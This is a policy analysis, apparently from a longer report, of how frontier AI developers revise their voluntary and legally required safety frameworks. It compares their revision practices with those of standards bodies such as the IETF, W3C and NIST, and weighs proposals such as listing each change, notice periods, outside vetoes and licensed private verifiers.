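Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July, 16 days before Anthropic updated its legally binding compliance framework to match. During those 16 days, the two documents presumably had different thresholds for automated research, and the older text in the framework was the one with legal force.

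The entries identify several thresholds without showing whether any became stricter or looser. Readers can work this out from the redlines for the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they cannot work it out for the compliance framework, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it by the time Zhu collected the documents.

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts sensitive passages from its published framework to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not require the developer to keep superseded versions available to the public. A developer can therefore publish every revision on time and still leave readers with only the latest text.

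Anthropic argued in its announcement of the compliance framework that SB 53 ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their transparency practices as models improve or competition grows. This is a fair claim about the duty to have a public framework, which a company can no longer drop, but it is less true of individual commitments within the framework, which a company can loosen under a general justification. Zhu found no decrease in silent changes after the act took effect.

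### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Readers would learn from the list what they had gained or lost, whereas a justification explains why the company revised its framework. Three earlier cases show the difference.

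| What the developer published | What an enumeration could have stated |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Discussion of improvements: was every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker. |
| Google DeepMind: definitions "sharpened" | AI research threshold: removed the "2x" example and the 2020–2024 baseline. Weaker. |
| OpenAI: no mention | Outside access: was a promise to continue it for model releases, now at OpenAI's discretion. Weaker. |

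Lawmakers could require developers to list each change without deciding which thresholds are safe. A company could still loosen any rule, as long as it described the change accurately. The people revising a framework already need to compare the old and new texts, so the extra work would mostly be writing down what they found.

Developers would still have to judge which changes are material and the direction of each change. The two AI models that rechecked a sample of Zhu's coding agreed closely with it on both points, with an alpha of 0.92 for direction. The disagreements were mainly about whether a developer had announced a change, which a company listing its own changes would not have to judge. But a company has an interest in how its own changes are classified.

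Some changes also strengthen a commitment in some ways and weaken it in others. Zhu marked 54 changes as mixed, more than a sixth of all the material changes to existing commitments. Anthropic's new weapons threshold, for example, requires more capability from the model but less damage from the weapon. If a list had to label each change as stronger or weaker, companies could choose the more favorable label. Describing both effects would be more informative.

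### How a complete list can hide a change

A company could also comply with a duty to list its changes and still make the important ones hard to find. Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes. If the company had listed them in the order they appeared, readers might have had to read dozens of entries on reports and committees to find the removal of the pause.

A redline marks a corrected comma in the same way as a deleted safeguard. Zhu warns that developers might comply in form only, by publishing redlines without flagging the material changes. But Zhu also suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically", which does not fit the requirement to state the direction of each change.

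A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring both a redline and a list of changes that puts weakened commitments first and wording changes in a separate section. The list would direct readers to the important changes, and the redline would let them check the list for omissions, though someone would still have to do the checking. If the only penalty for an inaccurate list were a small fine, a company might leave out an embarrassing change and correct the list only if someone noticed.

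The duty could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. A change from testing "every three months" to "every six months" is easy to identify as a weakening, but a developer that commits to testing "at appropriate intervals" can test less often without editing the text. A developer that disliked publishing lists of weakened commitments could make its framework vague once, list those changes, and have little to report afterwards. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" might provide some protection against this, but California's wording provides less.

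### The case for leaving the content to developers

Lawmakers could go further and forbid a developer to weaken certain commitments without permission. Anthropic argues for a more flexible approach. In an announcement, it called for a federal law that would require developers to make their safety practices public but would not prescribe technical methods that could become outdated. It also wanted the law to apply only to the largest developers, to avoid burdening start-ups.

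Anthropic has an interest in keeping control of its own rules, but its experience supports part of the argument. Its first policy set a testing interval and a safety margin. It abandoned both within thirteen months, the margin because it no longer believed that anyone could measure it reliably. If a legislature had written the same numbers into law, developers might have had to keep performing poor tests until the law changed. A ban on weakening commitments could also discourage companies from making strict ones, because they could never take them back.

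The reasons for caution about fixing technical methods in law apply less to rules on how a company changes its policy. Requiring a notice period, a public archive of old versions or a list of changes would not lock in any test or threshold. Developers could still correct their mistakes, and outsiders would have the time and information to object. California's legislators accepted in the text of SB 53 that public safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care", and the revision rule leaves most of that judgement to the companies.

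### Proposals for a federal law

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act.

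If Congress copied the revision rules from California and New York unchanged, developers across the country would have to publish and justify material modifications within 30 days. They would still not have to list the commitments they had weakened, and "material modification" would still need a definition. A federal law could also displace the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Several proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.

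## What the standards bodies and the AI developers do alike and differently

Standards bodies and AI developers both publish numbered or dated documents and revise them as they learn. They differ most in what has to happen before a change takes effect. At the IETF and W3C, other people have to agree to the change. NIST decides alone but has to hear objections first. An AI developer can usually approve a change in private and publish it the same day.

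| Practice | IETF | W3C | NIST | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text under each label | Yes, apart from repairs that keep the meaning | Yes for each dated copy, apart from limited repairs | Dated versions | Usually, but seven of the twelve have replaced a file under an old label |
| Unique identifier | RFC number | Dated web address | Number and date | Version number or date |
| Old versions available | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with drafts and comments | Some developers keep them |
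| Grades for changes | No, but key words have fixed strengths | Five classes | Separates substantive changes from others | No |
| Notice before adoption | At least four weeks | At least 60 days for a substantive correction | At least 30 or 90 days, depending on the document | No guaranteed period |
| Complete account of changes | Often a list, of varying detail | Names each amendment at the Last Call | Not required | Only where Anthropic published a redline |
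| Stated reasons | In the public discussion | In the group's decision and discussion | For every substantive change to a draft | Sometimes, but never from xAI |
| Consent of someone besides the author | Working group and steering group | Staff and members | No, though NIST must consult the NSA | No outside body |
| Right of appeal | Yes | Yes, by objection and members' vote | No | No |

The better developers label their documents almost as well as the standards bodies do, but developers' archives are less reliable. Zhu took fourteen files from the Internet Archive instead of from the developers' own sites.

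NIST is the closest model for a company that wants the final say over its own policy. NIST needs nobody's consent and offers no appeal, but it has committed to publishing drafts, waiting for comments and answering each one. A developer could do the same without giving up control.

### One word in five procedures

Suppose a document contains the sentence "External testers will have access before release", and somebody who wants to change "will" to "may" has the new wording ready on 1 March. The change would allow a developer to turn every tester away and still comply.

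In an IETF document, the old sentence would use MUST and the new one MAY. The engineer posts the draft on 1 March, and anyone who compares it with the published text can see the changed word. A tester can join the mailing list that day and object. If nobody can answer a sound objection, the chairs should not declare consensus. If they declare it anyway, everyone has at least two more weeks to comment during the Last Call, and one Area Director can hold up the draft. The steering group could not approve the change before 29 March, and a successful appeal would restore MUST.

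W3C would treat the edit as class 3, because a developer that refused access would violate the old wording but not the new. The group would show "may" beside "will" as a proposed change, and "will" would stay in force. A Last Call that opened on 1 March could not close before 30 April. Staff and members would then have to approve the change, and a formal objection would delay it until W3C resolved the dispute. A tester outside the membership could comment but not vote.

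Under the WHATWG's process, anyone could read the proposal in the public repository, and the editor could adopt it once two implementers supported it and none opposed it. Browser makers suffer if a change breaks compatibility, but the implementers of this proposal would be the AI developers. It would free them from a duty, and the testers could not veto it.

NIST would publish a draft and take comments until at least 31 March or 30 May, depending on the type of document. It would have to give a reason for the change and respond to every tester who commented, but it could still adopt "may" despite their objections.

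At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the change, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would give its opinion, and the board would decide. Outsiders might first see the new word on the day it took effect. At OpenAI, management would decide on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse the decision. Neither company would have to invite comments. If the sentence were in the framework a company had designated under California's law, the company could publish the change as late as 31 March. It might also argue that changing one verb was not a material modification.

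In 2025, OpenAI made nearly this change to its promise of outside access, without listing it. The change was hard to trace even by comparing the texts commitment by commitment. Zhu first recorded the promise as removed, and only after re-examination identified a discretionary clause in another section as its weaker replacement.

### How far the comparison holds

A technical standard lets many parties coordinate. If the IETF replaces one, a company can leave its product on the old version, and the product will still work with others that use that version. A safety policy, by contrast, restrains the company that wrote it. Once Anthropic had replaced version 2.2 of its policy, the archived copy was still evidence of what the company had promised, but it no longer restrained what the company did.

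Standards and AI safety policies also spread for different reasons. Engineers can refuse to adopt a bad standard, which gives its authors a reason to listen to them. A developer does not need anyone else to adopt its new policy, and most of the people whom a weaker safeguard would endanger have no similar leverage. Other developers may still copy a weaker policy simply because it is easier to follow. Williams and Freund worried that companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding its new reporting duties.

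Experts also cannot settle every question by consensus. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) traces private standard-setting back to products like screw threads and steel rails, where few people outside the industry cared about the choice. Even when lives were at stake, the goal could be uncontroversial, as it was in 1836 when the private Franklin Institute produced safety standards for the steam boilers that sometimes exploded on American riverboats. But people disagree about how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI, and Hadfield and Clark argue that this is a political choice, which engineers should not make for everyone else. Their argument applies more to the content of a safety policy than to the way a company revises it, because people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree that a company should say when it decides to accept more.

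Standards bodies also face commercial pressure. Their standards are usually voluntary, and the IETF dropped its limit on browser connections after the main browsers had stopped following it. Hadfield and Clark point out that most experts on the International Organization for Standardization's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. Large companies can pay people to do this full time, which small firms and public interest groups can rarely afford. If the twelve AI developers formed their own version of an IETF working group, they might easily reach rough consensus on using "may", the IETF's term for something optional.

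### What a developer can adopt alone

A developer could adopt most of the standards bodies' record-keeping without anyone's help. It could give every changed file a new identifier, even if the only change was a corrected surname. It could keep the old files at permanent addresses and publish a redline with each revision. It could also use W3C's test to identify substantive changes, and state whether each one made a rule stricter or looser.

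For fixed verbs, the developer could borrow the scale in Zhu's coding rules:

| Strength | Wording |
|---|---|
| Strongest | "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement such as "we test" |
| Second | "intend to", "aim to", "expect to" |
| Third | "may", "could", "consider" |
| Weakest | "recommend", "encourage" |

If a policy defined its verbs this way, changing "will" to "may" would lower the commitment by two levels, and the company could not easily present the change as a matter of style.

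Comment periods are harder for a developer to adopt alone. It could promise to publish any change that weakens its commitments 60 days before the change takes effect, then delete that promise the day before it wanted to make an unpopular change. Repealing the promise would therefore also have to require 60 days' notice. The IETF protects its own waiting periods in much the same way. Stricter commitments could take effect at once, since delaying them would only prolong the risk. A revision that tightened one part of a commitment and loosened another should probably wait the 60 days.

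A notice rule could be burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under a 60-day rule, the change could not have taken effect until 13 July. Anthropic would have had to announce the change by 23 March, meet the old standard, or release the model 52 days late. The same constraint would make the rule useful, because a company could no longer lower a standard just before it had to meet it.

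If a company ignored its own notice rule, critics could accuse it of a breach, which is easier to prove than bad judgement. If the rule were in a framework designated under California's law, the attorney general could presumably also enforce it. But a developer cannot independently approve its own amendments or impartially hear appeals against them. It also cannot credibly settle a dispute about what its own words mean, as OpenAI tried to do over GPT-5.3-Codex.

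### The argument that companies will drop the policies anyway

Better records and longer notice would achieve little if companies abandoned any commitment that became hard to keep. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, writing in a passage Gallagher quotes that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient."

Hermle and Leicht argued that a company has to spend billions of dollars on computing power to stay at the frontier, and that the investors and cloud companies that provide the money and machines expect a return. If a safety policy threatens that return, they can back a less cautious developer, so even a company whose founders cared mainly about safety would have to act as though it wanted to maximise profit. Hermle and Leicht doubted that public pressure would change this, since Meta had no such policy at the time and did not seem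 to have suffered for it. They also opposed basing laws on the companies' policies, because legislators would then start from rules the companies liked. They wanted people to focus much less on the policies and more on independent legislation.

Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, giving competition as one of its reasons. Gallagher also quotes Karnofsky, who wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think it had led Anthropic to unreasonable judgements.

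A policy can change a company even if the company later abandons it. To meet its old commitments, Anthropic had to build new protections for its model weights and new filters against dangerous requests. Version 3.0 weakened the commitment to build stronger safeguards later, but Williams and Freund note that it did not lower any already in place. A large organisation may find it easier to cancel a future project than to dismantle a team and procedures that already work. Abandoning a public promise also damages a company's reputation with employees and regulators, which makes the promise harder to abandon. The laws in California, New York and the EU are partly based on these policies, though the companies also liked that starting point.

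This reply makes a good case for having the policies but a weak one for relying on them when the stakes are highest. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already paid for and gave up the promise that could have cost it the most. Hermle and Leicht were right about the commitment that mattered most to their argument. Someone other than the company probably needs a say in whether a promise like that can be withdrawn.

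### A trust or a board

The simplest way to add a second party is to give a veto to a body that already exists. Anthropic's Trust must already approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could also require its board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. It could likewise require the Trust's consent before weakening a commitment. The trustees would then see a change from "will" to "may" before the public did, and could reject it.

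However, Anthropic's board could take that power away unless the Trust had to consent. Even a secure legal power may be hard to use. Hermle and Leicht pointed to November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

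In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company cannot veto reports by the six METR staff it has admitted, but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's terms, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), let the company redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

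Evaluators in this position might learn of a weaker commitment while it was still a draft. If the company let them, they could also check its list of changes for omissions before publication. These terms give them a right to report what they find, but no power to stop a revision.

Kalkar and colleagues object that such arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. They also cite research that found that evaluators and developers' staff have close social ties and often think about AI risk in similar ways. They propose that, before testing begins, evaluators record their questions and the evidence they need. If a company refused to provide something, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding information. If a similar arbitrator had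 existed in February 2026, it could have ruled on what OpenAI's framework required before the company released GPT-5.3-Codex.

An evaluator still has to judge compliance against the company's text. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its legal compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. After the change to "may", an auditor would have to find a developer fully compliant even if it admitted no testers.

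### A board that writes the rules

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write the text. In the United States, the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for public companies, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Under a similar board for AI safety, a developer that wanted "may" in the rule on admitting testers would have to persuade the board, and the weaker rule would then apply to its competitors too. Otherwise, every company under the board's rules would have to keep admitting testers, so none would fall behind the others by doing so.

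Companies would still have a lot of influence. Hadfield and Clark cite research on the accounting board which found that industry groups sent 60 to 65 per cent of the responses to its discussion papers and drafts. It is also unclear whether anyone knows enough to write good rules. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. A new board could avoid much of this difficulty by starting with rules about notice, archives and lists of changes.

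### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. The government sets the required outcome, such as high confidence that attackers cannot use a model to help non-state groups produce biological weapons. Private firms develop ways to test for that outcome and apply for licences, which a group of experts grants on the government's behalf. Every developer of frontier models must buy the services of a licensed firm. Developers can choose among the firms and switch between them, but the firms are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency. The government checks whether each firm achieves the required outcome and can revoke its licence if it does not.

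Under this system, the regulator could require access before release as a condition of its service. A developer could not make that access optional by editing its own policy, but it could look for a more lenient regulator, and a regulator that wanted the developer's business might be tempted to relax the requirement.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and give two examples of failed oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, the US aviation regulator had too little money to oversee the company properly. Hadfield and Clark also warn that an industry with only two or three companies may be too small to support several competing regulators. That could be a problem for frontier AI, since few companies train the most capable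 models. Clark's employer would be one of the regulated companies, which is a reason to look closely at how much choice the plan gives these companies.

Lawmakers in the United States have taken a more limited step, towards organisations that check developers' work. Kalkar and colleagues describe several of the laws and bills:

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 |
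| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets organisations qualify as official verifiers, but does not require developers to use them |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to undergo assessment by licensed verifiers every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft June 2026 | Would license verifiers and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |

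The protection in the last draft resembles the rating agencies' immunity, which Hadfield and Clark criticise, although the verifiers would at least need a government licence. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, these measures are about assessing developers and their models, and none requires a developer to get a verifier's consent before weakening its own framework.

### Whether heavier rules would lead developers to promise less

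A developer that expects trouble whenever it relaxes a commitment may decide not to make the commitment. In an invented example, a detailed promise about testing is worth 5 points to a company's reputation, and the company sees a 30 per cent chance that it will later need to relax the promise. If relaxing it would do 10 points of harm through delay and criticism, the expected harm is 3, and the company makes the promise. If a new rule raises the harm to 20, the expected harm is 6, and the company leaves the promise out. Critics who publicise only broken or weakened promises create the same incentive, because they embarrass only companies that made promises.

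In the example, the rule has probably deprived the public of a useful safeguard, because there was a 70 per cent chance that the company would never have needed to relax the promise. One partial answer to this objection is that the public loses little when a company declines to make a promise it would not have kept, and that a shorter list of reliable commitments may be more useful than a long list of doubtful ones.

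Lawmakers or developers could reduce that loss by matching the procedure to the commitment. Listing every change takes little work, so that requirement could cover the whole policy. A long notice period or an outside veto is more burdensome, and could cover only the commitments that a company marks as firm. A safety policy could state beside each commitment how the company may change it, much as a W3C standard must state from the start whether it will accept new features. Readers would then know which promises, if any, the company was willing to make hard to withdraw.

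It also helps if companies are penalised for leaving commitments out. California and New York already require large developers to cover certain subjects, and organisations that grade the frameworks can give a missing commitment a lower mark than one that a company made and later openly relaxed. If the company lost 2 by leaving out the testing promise, making the promise would be worth 7 in all. That is more than the expected loss of 6, so the company would make the promise even under the heavier rule.
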